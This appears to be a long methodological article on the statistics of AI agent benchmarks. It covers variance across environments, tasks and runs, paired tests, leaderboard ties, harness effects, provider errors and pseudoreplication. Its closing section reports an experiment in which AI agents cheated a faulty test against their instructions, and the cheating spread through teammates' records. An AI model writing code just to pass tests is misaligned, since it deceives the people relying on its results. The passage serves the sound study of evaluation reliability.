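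The derivation assumes that the tasks are drawn at random from one population, but benchmark authors rarely choose them that way. Milletarì and Kundu imagine an agent that faces two tasks. One comes up 75 percent of the time, and the agent solves it with probability 0.2. The other comes up 25 percent of the time, and the agent solves it with probability 0.8. The agent's success rate in practice is 35 percent. A benchmark that weighted the two tasks equally would estimate that rate at 50 percent, however many attempts it included.

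### The variance of a lead

A comparison of two agents needs the variance of the difference between their scores. With a third level for environments, this is

variance of the difference = 2 × [σ²_env/E + σ²_task/(ET) + σ²_run/(ETR)]

where E is the number of environments, T the number of tasks in each and R the number of runs of each task. Each σ measures how far an agent's performance shifts relative to that of other agents, so anything that affects all agents equally drops out. If a second shop is ten points harder for everyone, that adds nothing to σ_env. If A gains five points there and B loses five, it does. In the same way, σ_task is large when some tasks suit A and others suit B, and σ_run covers luck within a single task.

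The factor of 2 comes from counting both agents' shifts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks scored by language models, uses the same factor in its formula for the smallest detectable difference between two systems, 1.96 × √(2σ²), where σ² is the error variance of one system's score. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) derive a formula that also has terms for the harness, which the version here holds fixed.

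Suppose σ_env is 6 points, σ_task is 30 and σ_run is 35. These values are invented, though a σ_run of 35 gives a run-to-run standard deviation of 5.5 points over 40 tasks, close to the 5.3 borrowed earlier for the shop.

| Design | Attempts per agent | σ²_env/E | σ²_task/(ET) | σ²_run/(ETR) | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 shop, 40 tasks, 1 run | 40 | 36.0 | 22.5 | 30.6 | 13.4 |
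| 1 shop, 40 tasks, 10 runs | 400 | 36.0 | 22.5 | 3.1 | 11.1 |
| 1 shop, 400 tasks, 1 run | 400 | 36.0 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| 10 shops, 4 tasks each, 1 run | 40 | 3.6 | 22.5 | 30.6 | 10.7 |
| 10 shops, 40 tasks each, 1 run | 400 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

The first row describes the shop's actual design. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a lead must exceed 1.96 × 13.4, or about 26 points, to show that one agent is better across shops in general. No lead in the corrected table is that large.

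Running every task ten times takes 360 more attempts per agent and lowers the standard deviation to 11.1. Spreading the original 40 attempts over ten shops lowers it to 10.7 with no extra attempts. While E is 1, the first term stays at 36, so even unlimited runs of the same 40 tasks would lower the standard deviation only to 10.8, and unlimited new tasks in the one shop would lower it only to 8.5.

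This advantage depends on the invented values. If σ_env were 2 points, ten runs of each task would give a standard deviation of 7.7, and spreading the 40 attempts over ten shops would give 10.3. Using ten shops also takes more work, since someone has to build the other nine.

The shop can't work out the right values from its own run. With one attempt per task, it can't tell whether A failed a task because the task suits A badly or because A was unlucky, so it can't separate σ_task from σ_run. *Ask Which, Not How Good* repeats each measurement three times for a similar reason. With only one environment, the shop can't estimate σ_env either.

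### A paired test for the four agents

A claim about similar tasks in the same shop is easier to test, because the test only has to estimate the combined effect of task choice and luck, and one run is enough for that. All four agents attempted the same 40 tasks, so the shop can compare any two task by task.

In the original table, A and B both solved 19 tasks and both failed 10. Those 29 tasks favour neither agent. Of the remaining 11, A alone solved seven and B alone solved four. If neither agent were better, each of the 11 would be equally likely to go to A or to B, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as seven to four, in either direction, is

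p = 2 × [C(11, 7) + C(11, 8) + … + C(11, 11)] / 2¹¹ = 2 × 562 / 2,048 = 0.55

This is the exact McNemar test. It gives the following results for A's leads over B and D:

| Comparison | Solved by A alone | Solved by the other alone | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, original scores | 7 | 4 | 0.55 |
| A and D, original scores | 14 | 3 | 0.013 |
| A and D, corrected scores | 8 | 3 | 0.23 |

A's lead over D was no longer convincing after the shop repaired its scoring code. A lost six credits, all for tasks that D had failed, so the number of tasks that only A passed fell from 14 to 8. A p-value measures how easily chance could produce the recorded results, and it doesn't account for errors in how the scoring code recorded them.

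Pairing the scores by task makes the test more sensitive. If the shop treated A and B as having faced separate lists of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their original scores would be 10.9 points. Pairing reduces it to 8.2 points because tasks that are hard for both agents no longer add noise to the comparison.

Four agents make six pairs, and the more pairs the shop tests, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. If all four agents were equally good, at least one pair would have a p-value below 0.05 about one time in five. Holm's method, a common correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If A against D gave the smallest of the six p-values, it would rise from 0.013 to 0.076. The shop could keep the 0.013 only if it had decided before the run that this was the one comparison it cared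 about.

B leads A by two tasks in the corrected table, which cannot be significant however their results overlap. Even if B solved every task that A solved and two more, p would be 0.5. With five more, p would still be 0.06, so a lead of fewer than six tasks can never reach 0.05 in this test, however long the task list is.

### Ties at the top of leaderboards

The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard has 500 tasks, so a gap of six tasks is 1.2 percentage points. Neighbouring entries near the top are usually closer than that. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the exact McNemar test on each of the 29 pairs of neighbours among the top thirty entries and found no significant difference in any of them. The median gap was one task. The top two entries each solved 396 tasks, 378 of them the same, so each solved 18 that the other did not.

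The same test does detect larger differences. On a version of SWE-bench with 2,294 tasks, where 24 entries scored from 0.2 to 52.6 percent, it found a significant difference in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. Even among the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified, 194 of the 435 possible pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and 41 did after it.

A benchmark has fewer useful tasks for comparing strong agents than its length suggests. The top ten entries all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed another 51, so only the remaining 164 can affect their order. But across all 134 entries, 94 percent of the tasks distinguish at least one entry from another.

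Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, sort agents into tiers by going down the ranking and starting a new tier whenever an agent is significantly worse than the leader of the current one. To see how large a gap chance could produce, they shuffle the agents' names within each task many times. They test all pairs together to keep the risk of any false split near 5 percent. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified form one tier, as do the top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0. OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer use, has two tiers. On all three benchmarks, no two agents next to each other in the ranking differ significantly.

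A test that never finds a difference would produce the same result, so Dong and colleagues checked how small a gap their test could detect. It detects a gap of about 6.3 points 80 percent of the time, and it put ten real entries spaced 5.7 points apart into ten separate tiers. The largest gap between neighbours in the SWE-bench top ten was 1.4 points. In September 2024, when the top ten spanned 19.2 points, the test sorted them into three tiers.

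The number of tiers also depends on the tasks. When Dong and colleagues drew new lists at random from the same 500 tasks, the top ten agents split into two tiers on 59 percent of the lists. Being in the same tier doesn't prove that agents are equally good, as Liu and colleagues stress about their own groups. A longer list of tasks might separate the agents.

Scoring each task in more detail can help distinguish models without adding tasks. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests, and its official contest scores separate the top ten models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues reduced these results to pass or fail, based on whether the model beat the median human contestant, all ten models fell into one tier. Giving extra credit for how far a model exceeded the median restored the three tiers, because the top models differed mainly in that margin. Partial credit for results below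 the median did not restore them. Extra credit above the reference score did not help on other benchmarks, where few runs beat the reference or pass/fail results already separated the top models.

### Whether luck or task choice matters more

Two of the studies with repeated runs seem to disagree about how much luck matters. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated the flight-delay job 312 times and found that results varied more between identical runs than between agents. Vrdoljak and colleagues found that luck hardly mattered on ExpertCrowd-SWE, a set of 100 programming tasks that seven models attempted five times each. Their 95 percent intervals are ±0.4 to ±1.9 points for run-to-run variation and ±3.3 to ±5.5 points for the choice of tasks, two to ten times as wide.

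The variance formula explains both results. For a study of 100 tasks with five runs of each, it divides σ²_run by 500 but σ²_task by only 100. With the invented values from the shop, luck would contribute a standard deviation of 1.6 points to each agent's score, and the choice of tasks would contribute 3.0. The flight-delay study compared agents on one job to find which does best at that job, so the choice of tasks didn't matter and luck was the main source of variance left to measure. If someone used the same data to claim that one agent is better at machine-learning jobs in general, T would be 1 and σ²_task would count in full, because the 52 runs of each pairing would not reduce it.

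Averaging also narrows the run-to-run intervals of Vrdoljak and colleagues, which describe the mean of five runs. For a single run, the intervals would be √5 times as wide, or about ±0.9 to ±4.2 points. Someone with one run of 100 tasks therefore has to allow for both chance variation between runs and the choice of tasks, since neither is negligible.

A paired comparison removes the task variation that all models share. This helps only a little for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, because they do well on different tasks. Their task scores correlate at 0.42 and differ by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. Claude Opus 5.5's average lead of 3.6 points has a paired 95 percent interval from −1.4 to +9.7, so another list of tasks could have put GPT-6 Astra first. Its lead of 20.8 points over Claude Fable 5.1 has an interval from 16.9 to 25.3.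 The seven models fall into four tiers, with the top two models in the first and the bottom three in the last.

### What changes in another environment

All these intervals assume that new tasks would resemble the old ones. Scores on DeepSWE, another benchmark of original programming tasks, suggest how much results can change when the tasks differ. Four of the models tested by Vrdoljak and colleagues score within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE (71.4 to 72.3 percent) but span 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The top two models are the same on both benchmarks, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks third of seven on one and sixth on the other.

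Vrdoljak and colleagues call this comparison indicative rather than controlled, since the benchmarks differ in scoring and harness as well as tasks. Scoring alone probably doesn't explain the difference in results. DeepSWE gives only pass or fail, while ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit, but even if only full credit counted on ExpertCrowd-SWE, the four models' scores would span 23.6 points. The choice of tasks may explain more, because Vrdoljak and colleagues selected their final 100 for being difficult for current frontier models, which makes them far from a random sample of programming work.

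Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran a cleaner test by changing only the data. The agents in the flight-delay job had checked their progress on flights from 2006, and the original scores came from other flights that year. The researchers retrained all 464 working programs the same way as before and scored them on a million flights from 2007.

| Measure | 2006 flights | 2007 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the original program | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
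| Rule-abiding runs that did worse than the original program | 0 of 446 | 33 of 446 |
| Spread between the averages of the six pairings | 0.0095 | 0.0021 |
| Median run-to-run standard deviation | 0.0107 | 0.0060 |
| Gain from the larger model | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |

Two thirds of the average gain disappeared on the later flights. The original program scored slightly better on these flights than on the 2006 flights, so they were not harder to predict. The gain probably shrank because the agents kept whichever changes raised the score on 2006 data, including some that worked only for that year, although Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not test this. The larger model was still detectably better, but the agent that had seemed to benefit most from it no longer stood out. Within a pairing, runs' ranks on the 2006 and 2007 flights were only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.38.

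The person who builds an environment can also affect the scores. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real company's records and gave three agents eight tasks based on events there. In half of the 192 runs, the agent could see everything an employee in the relevant job could see, which was 775 files for some jobs. In the other half, it saw only the files one of two industry experts had chosen for the task, typically about nine. The tasks, scoring criteria and agents stayed the same.

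Agents met 68.0 percent of the criteria with the full set of files and 76.7 percent with an expert's selection. They did worse with the full set because they more often failed to find the evidence. Once an agent had read the necessary files, it met a criterion about equally often in both settings, 84.2 percent of the time with the full set and 82.7 percent with the selection. Replacing one expert's selection with the other's changed the result on a task by 6.6 points on average. Some of that change is probably luck, because each result came from only six runs.

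The agents' scores did not all drop by the same amount, and unequal drops can change a ranking. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with the full set of files and by 7.7 points with the experts' selections, although the overall order of the three agents stayed the same. Eight tasks in one company are too few to estimate σ_env, but σ_env describes this kind of shift, which here came from the choice of files, a choice that many benchmarks don't report.

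Sometimes a single detail of an environment is responsible for a result. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which models play an obscure board game repeatedly and try to improve. GPT-6 Astra's scores rose sharply because it had worked out how to use one card to avoid much of the game's planning. This was a legitimate strategy, and the best human player used it too. Epoch AI still banned the card because it wanted to measure learning in general rather than whether a model could find one trick. The ban made no significant difference for several other leading models.

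### Why large gaps carry over better than close ranks

An agent's results in one environment can still be informative about its results in another. In *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), four agents wrote and improved programs that control simulated cars, robots and similar systems. GPT-5.5 finished first or second in all 16 environments. If the rankings were random, a given agent would do this about once in 65,000 attempts, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The test has limits, since each agent had one run per environment and GPT-5.5 used a different harness from the other three.

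The full results also show how misleading one environment can be. GPT-5.5 came first in nine environments and second in seven, so someone who ran only one of the 16 would have had a 44 percent chance of seeing another agent come first. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came last of the four agents overall, won a driving task set at a roundabout. GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek in the other 15 environments, but it beat its closest rival, Claude Opus 4.7, in only 11 of the 16.

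Broader data also suggest that much of a model's ability is shared across tasks. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of capability and uses it to predict how well each model should play the board game. Some models play better or worse than predicted, but there is still an overall trend. Hardy and colleagues estimated each model's lasting ability from nine agent benchmarks and compared the resulting ranking with the rankings on four benchmarks they had left out. On average, the rankings agreed on about 89 percent of pairs of models, compared with 73 percent when models were ranked by a simple average of scores. Each comparison included only 6 to 20 models, so the advantage over the simple average is uncertain.

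The same analysis gives a rough idea of how often two models keep their order. Hardy and colleagues used 29,923 attempts by 54 models, and measured performance in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Lasting differences between models had a standard deviation of 0.78, and lasting differences in how well a model suited a harness had one of 0.36. Shifts specific to one benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.52, and shifts specific to a benchmark and harness together had one of 0.55. If two benchmarks use the same harness, the correlation between models' true standings on them is then

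r = (0.78² + 0.36²) / (0.78² + 0.36² + 0.52² + 0.55²) = 0.56

If the differences follow bell curves, the chance that two models picked at random keep their order from one benchmark to the other is

q = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

or 69 percent. That is close to the 70 percent invented earlier for the shop, though the estimates behind it are imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the 0.52 alone runs from 0.12 to 0.80.

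The earlier calculation for the shop treated q as the same for every pair, but it depends strongly on the size of the gap. Let d be A's average lead over B across all environments. In any one environment, the true lead varies around d with a standard deviation of σ_env√2, so the chance that B is actually better there is

P(reversal) = Φ(−d / (σ_env√2))

If σ_env is 6 points, a lasting lead of 3 points reverses in 36 percent of environments, a lead of 10 points in 12 percent, and a lead of 20 points in less than 1 percent. The top entries on a leaderboard are usually a point or two apart, so their order is the part of the ranking most likely to change in a different environment.

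A high correlation between two rankings can hide such reversals. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, analysed a mathematics competition and a benchmark of tool use with a statistical model that separates an agent's ability from the difficulty of each task. The rankings stayed stable when they allowed for extra variation between repeated attempts, with a correlation of at least 0.995. This is good evidence that the overall order doesn't depend on statistical details, but it seems to apply only to rankings on the same tasks, not to a new environment. The top of the ranking could also still change. With 20 agents, three pairs of neighbours can swap places, including first and second, and the rank correlation will still be above 0.995. Buran and Čadek warn that standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty, which affects comparisons between pairs of agents.

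Evaluators who want a ranking that holds more widely can spread the same effort over more environments. Hardy and colleagues define reliability as the share of the variance in models' scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. They project that reliability would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine, for the same total number of tasks. Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each would cost an estimated $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71. The projection assumes that the benchmarks are similarly informative, so adding a less informative one might not help.

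If the shop had no prior opinion about the agents, the invented values would imply roughly an 87 percent chance that B, which leads D by 17.5 points in the corrected scores, is also better than D in another shop of the same kind. For B's 5-point lead over A, the chance would be roughly 62 percent.

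## Separating the model from its harness and settings

Even if B went on to beat A in nine more shops, that would not show that B has the better model. If outside suppliers built the agents, model A has run only in A's harness and model B only in B's. Their corrected scores are 50 and 55 percent, and nobody has tried the other two combinations. This table fills the gaps with invented scores:

| | A's harness | B's harness |
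|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 45 (invented) |
| Model B | 40 (invented) | 55 |

With these numbers, model A is ten points better than model B in A's harness and ten points worse in B's. Putting model B into A's harness costs agent A ten points, and moving model A to B's harness costs it five. Together the two changes should cost 15 points, but making both produces agent B, which scores five points more than agent A. The missing 20 points are the interaction, the part of a score that depends on how well the model and harness suit each other:

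55 − 50 = (40 − 50) + (45 − 50) + 20

The shop's run produced only two scores, 50 and 55. The lead comes entirely from the model if each model would score the same in either harness, and entirely from the harness if both models would score the same in any given harness. No analysis of the run can decide between these cases, because both would produce the same two scores. Repeating the run or adding tasks would only measure the 50 and the 55 more precisely.

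In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested ten configurations five times each on 37 physics tasks, for a total of 1,850 runs. Every model ran in a commercial harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which makes it hard to separate the model's effect on the results from the harness's. They write that they cannot cleanly rank the underlying models. This is less of a problem when comparing two models that ran in the same harness, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code.

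### How much a change of harness moves a score

In 2025, changing only the harness moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its own harness in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, so its scores from before and after the upgrade come from different configurations.

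The public leaderboard for the same benchmark shows wider ranges. Liu and colleagues, who found no significant gaps between adjacent entries at the top, also compared entries that share a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine harnesses and solves between 33.6 and 63.4 percent of the tasks, a range of 29.8 points. The top thirty entries span only 8.8 points. The relative ranking of some harnesses also changed with the model they used.

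These ranges do not isolate the effect of the harness, because each team chose its model and harness together and tuned them for as long as it liked. One team submitted a harness under the same name with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times and scored 39.6, 55.4 and 62.8 percent. Fewer than half of the entries have a single usable label for their model.

Comparing single runs also mixes the effect of the harness with random variation. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured both by running seven models in three harnesses and repeating runs with nothing changed. On 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks in the median case. Changing the harness also changed the outcome of 13 percent, and changing the model changed 26 percent. No harness was clearly better than the others when results were averaged over the models.

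Some pairs of model and harness were exceptions. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in the OpenCode harness than in the other two. OpenCode does not prompt a model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit, and 34 attempts ended that way, of which 33 failed. But on the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in one of the other harnesses. Correcting every model's score by a fixed number of points for its harness would therefore make some comparisons worse.

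### Twelve models in five harnesses

To find out how much a ranking of models depends on the harness, evaluators have to run every model in every harness. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve models in five harnesses, leaving out one of the 60 combinations. The 100 tasks are everyday requests, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Each of the 59 combinations attempted every task nine times, three at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 53,100 attempts.

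The harnesses' average scores ranged only from 42.9 to 45.2 percent. Among the eleven models that ran in all five harnesses, differences between models account for 95.7 percent of the variance in scores and differences between harnesses for 0.4 percent. The interaction between model and harness, which here includes some noise, accounts for the other 4.0 percent. In a 2026 analysis of many benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* similarly reports that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects.

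The shares of variance attributed to the model and the harness depend heavily on which models are tested. In ShellBench, the weakest model scored 18.8 percent and the strongest 62.5 percent. Adding a weak model increases the model's share of the variance, even if the harnesses affect scores as much as before. Among the five best models, the model accounts for 65.6 percent of the variance and the harness for 16.5 percent.

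The three leading models beat each of the eight weakest in every harness, but their own order changed:

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 62.4 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| Pi | 65.3 | 61.0 | 62.6 |
| Hermes | 64.7 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| Codex | 64.7 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| Claude Code | 55.4 | 63.0 | 53.2 |
| Average | 62.5 | 61.9 | 61.4 |

Each of the three models comes first in at least one harness. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi and trails it by 7.6 in Claude Code. Luck between runs is unlikely to explain this 11.9-point swing, since each score averages three attempts and the median standard deviation between attempts was 2.0. When each model is scored in its best harness, the two tie at 65.3.

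Studies with this many combinations measure the interaction from averages. Using the definition in *MedicalHarness* (2026), it is

interaction = pair's score − model's average − harness's average + overall average

The interaction for GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code is 55.4 − 62.5 − 42.9 + 44.7, or −5.3 points. For Claude Fable 5.2, it is +2.9 points. GPT-6 Astra leads by 0.6 points on average, but its interaction is 8.2 points lower, so it trails by 7.6 points in Claude Code. The general effect of Claude Code cancels because both models ran in it, but the interactions do not.

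*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger swing from single runs of 63 command-line tasks. In OpenHands, an open-source harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In Pi, Claude solved 19 and GPT-6 Astra solved 38. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands is too small to be significant in the paired test used earlier for the shop. GPT-6 Astra's 19-task lead in Pi would be significant however the solved tasks overlap, if it were the only comparison. The harness therefore almost certainly changed the size of the gap, but whether it reversed the order is less certain.

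### Instructions, time and other settings

Two agents can share a harness and still differ in their instructions or limits. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied five settings of one agent, including the information in its instructions, its time limit and the size of its model. The agent had to find and operate specialised scientific software, for example to estimate from images how far away galaxies are. The researchers ran all 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks.

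On the three tasks where the specialised software beats the agent's own model, changing the instructions moved the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the standard deviation between identical runs, and changing the model moved it by 0.2 to 1.3 times. This doesn't mean that instructions matter more than models in general, because the instructions ranged from no hints to a complete recipe, while the models were three sizes from one family. In a further test with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered most.

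The effect of extra time also depended on the model. With more time, the large model finished more runs and scored higher on them. The two smaller models also finished more runs, but their average score fell. Giving every model the same time limit can therefore affect the gap between two models. Even among serious attempts, about 54 percent of the variance was between repeat runs of the same setup, so a single run of each setting would be a poor guide to which setting helped.

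### A common harness or the complete agent

Many evaluators respond to these problems by running every model in the same harness. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety uses Terminus-2, a harness whose only tool is a command line, to make the comparison fair. Epoch AI points to another advantage of using one harness, which is that an evaluator who customises it for each model may end up tuning it to the test, so that the scores partly measure the evaluator's effort.

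The opposing argument is that evaluators should rank a model and its harness as a pair, because people use them together. A bare command line may also lack tools that a model needs to do its best work. Liu and colleagues advise organisations to test candidate models in the harness they will deploy, and Li and colleagues want evaluators to consider the task as well.

Both sides are right about different claims, in line with the argument by Zhu and colleagues that agent performance is not a single target:

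| Design | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Each model in its own harness | Agent A beats agent B | Whether the model or the harness is responsible |
| All models in one harness | Model A beats model B in this harness | Their order in other harnesses |
| Every model in every harness | The order holds, or changes, across these harnesses | Their order in harnesses nobody tried |

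The second design is better than the first for tracking progress in models. Terminal-Bench uses both. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), it runs each model in Terminus-2 and also in its developer's preferred harness, if there is one. If both designs rank two models in the same order, the claim that one model is better becomes more credible, although both harnesses could still happen to suit that model better.

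A shared harness can favour one model through details that look neutral. In the version of Pi that Li and colleagues used, a command can run forever unless the model sets a time limit for it. GPT-6 Astra set limits on more than half of its commands. Kimi K3 set no limit when it opened an image editor with a script that never closed the program. The command hung until the task's 40-minute deadline, and Kimi scored 0. Kimi made the same mistake in another harness, openJiuwen, but that harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned an error. Kimi then found the cause, checked the image and scored 1. The score was partly luck, because the stuck command had already saved the file.

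OpenHands put Kimi at a different disadvantage. It ends a run when a model repeats the same failing action, and 48 of the 55 runs it stopped this way were Kimi's, mostly because Kimi kept sending edits without the text to insert. Sending valid edits is part of using tools well, so these failures are evidence about Kimi's tool use, but they don't show much about whether it could have solved the tasks with a clearer error message or a different editing tool.

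Giving every model its developer's harness does not reliably remove the disadvantage. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two of three benchmarks, but Codex was not GPT-6 Astra's best on any of them. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compares developers' harnesses with a neutral one on the same 80 coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in its developer's harness than in the neutral one, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher. Neither difference was significant, but the intervals include effects of several points in either direction.

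### Checks on a single run

The record of a run cannot show how untested combinations of model, harness and settings would have performed. It can still show that a limit, a setting or a hosting company held one agent back.

The record should give the exact versions of the model and the harness. Before each batch of runs, Arjmandi's software compared the model name returned by the company hosting the model with the name requested. Asking the model about itself is not a reliable substitute. Arjmandi asked a DeepSeek model when its training data ended and got three different dates.

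**Time and token limits.** The evaluator should count how many of each agent's attempts ended at a limit. Arjmandi set a 20-minute limit on every attempt, and 22 of the 81 attempts that reached it had already produced a correct solution. These count as successes if the score is for solving the task, but not if it is for finishing unaided, so the write-up should state which rule was used.

**Refused and truncated calls.** A provider may reject a request because the agent has sent too many, or it may cut a reply short. In the tests by Li and colleagues, provider errors interrupted 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in Pi on the command-line tasks, and all 25 counted as failures. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate valid completion rate, the share of attempts that end normally with a result the grader can read, whether or not it is correct. A low rate for one agent is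 a reason to read its trajectories. In ShellBench, Muse Wonder Full, a model from Meta, left no files in 18.9 percent of its attempts in Claude Code, but it left files in every attempt in Pi. It scored 38.1 percent in Claude Code and 56.0 percent in Pi. On τ-bench, one harness often exited before the grader started.

**Reasoning effort.** Many models have a setting that controls how long they reason before acting. At the lowest setting in ShellBench, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed Muse Wonder Full by 9.1 points, and at the highest it led by 5.1. Koc and colleagues treat the levels as comparable only within a model, so setting every model to "high" does not give them all the same amount of reasoning. The setting may also fail to reach the model. In Epoch AI's 2025 tests, Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct setting for the open-weight model gpt-oss, which then performed the same at all three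 levels. Checking the number of reasoning tokens in the log can help detect this error.

Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through different providers on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions, and found that every model's score varied by provider. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports 15 providers for one of the models, GLM-4.6. Some providers rejected requests, returned empty replies or enforced a lower token limit than they advertised. Epoch AI chose to count errors that persisted after three retries as wrong answers, so the differences partly reflect the reliability of the service. The interface used to reach a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and a standard one. Services that forward requests to several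 providers may also switch between them unless the evaluator fixes one. Koc and colleagues left out their sixtieth combination because they could not fix the provider without modifying the harness.

Counting interrupted attempts as successes shows whether the interruptions could have changed the order. If provider errors interrupted eight of agent D's 25 failed attempts and none of the other agents', D could have earned up to 23 credits, one more than B, so it might not have finished last. If errors interrupted only two, D would have at most 17 credits, still behind A and C, which have 20 each.

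## Counting agents that share one world

The shop can count interruptions separately for each of its four agents because every conversation started from a fresh copy of the database, so no agent could help or hurt another. This would not hold if all four served customers from one live stockroom. If A gave its customer the last kettle, B could not exchange a kettle for the next customer and would fail a task that it might have solved. If B got to the kettle first, A would fail instead. Which agent was quicker would change the gap between them by two tasks, which is B's whole lead over A.

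Many test worlds work like this stockroom. The agents trade, copy one another's work, steal and draw on the same supplies, so one early event can change every later score. Scores from ten such agents may therefore contain little more information than a single result.

### Why the world is the unit

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes a simulated network that handles a million data packets in a single run. All the packets cross the same network under the same conditions, so the researcher has observed one network a million times. Treating the packets as a million independent results is called pseudoreplication.

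Biologists face the same problem with animals that live together. *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest thing a researcher can assign to a treatment independently. If all the mice in a cage eat the same diet, the unit is the cage. By the same reasoning, if ten agents share a world and all use the same model, the unit is the world. Scientists often count the wrong unit. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) checked a sample of studies that treated parent animals and measured their offspring, and found that only 22 percent had repeated the right unit and 46 percent contained pseudoreplication.

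A short calculation shows how much the mistake matters. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in the same world, which is also the share of all variation that comes from differences between worlds. (Statisticians call it the intraclass correlation, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses it to measure how inconsistent agents are.) If one agent's outcome has variance σ², the average over m agents in one world has variance

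σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent agents would give σ²/m, so the m agents are worth only

effective number = m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

| Correlation ρ | Ten agents are worth | The tenth agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.003 |

The effective number of independent agents in one world cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes for agents in the same world. If ρ is 0.8, doubling the number of agents from 10 to 20 raises the effective number only from 1.22 to 1.23, but adding a second world of 10 agents raises it to 2.44. Estimating ρ requires more than one world, just as estimating the variation between runs requires more than one run.

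The formula applies to averages, such as the survival rate of ten agents on one model. A high ρ can help when comparing two agents in the same world, because their shared luck cancels out. But if they compete so that one's gain is the other's loss, ρ between them is negative and the gap between their scores becomes noisier.

### How one agent's cheating changes the others

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how strongly agents influence one another. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy a test and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. In the team experiments, agents could open a record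 of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted it.

When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work. Among live teammates, part of such a gap could come from the problem itself, because a problem that leads the first agent to cheat may lead the others to cheat too. Vaid's stronger evidence therefore comes from planted records, where only one feature changed at a time. Adding a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1.

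Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat it saw, but 59 of the 172 agents who then found a cheat in the record still cheated. Good conduct also spread, as when an honest agent's warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 in one experiment without accepted labels.

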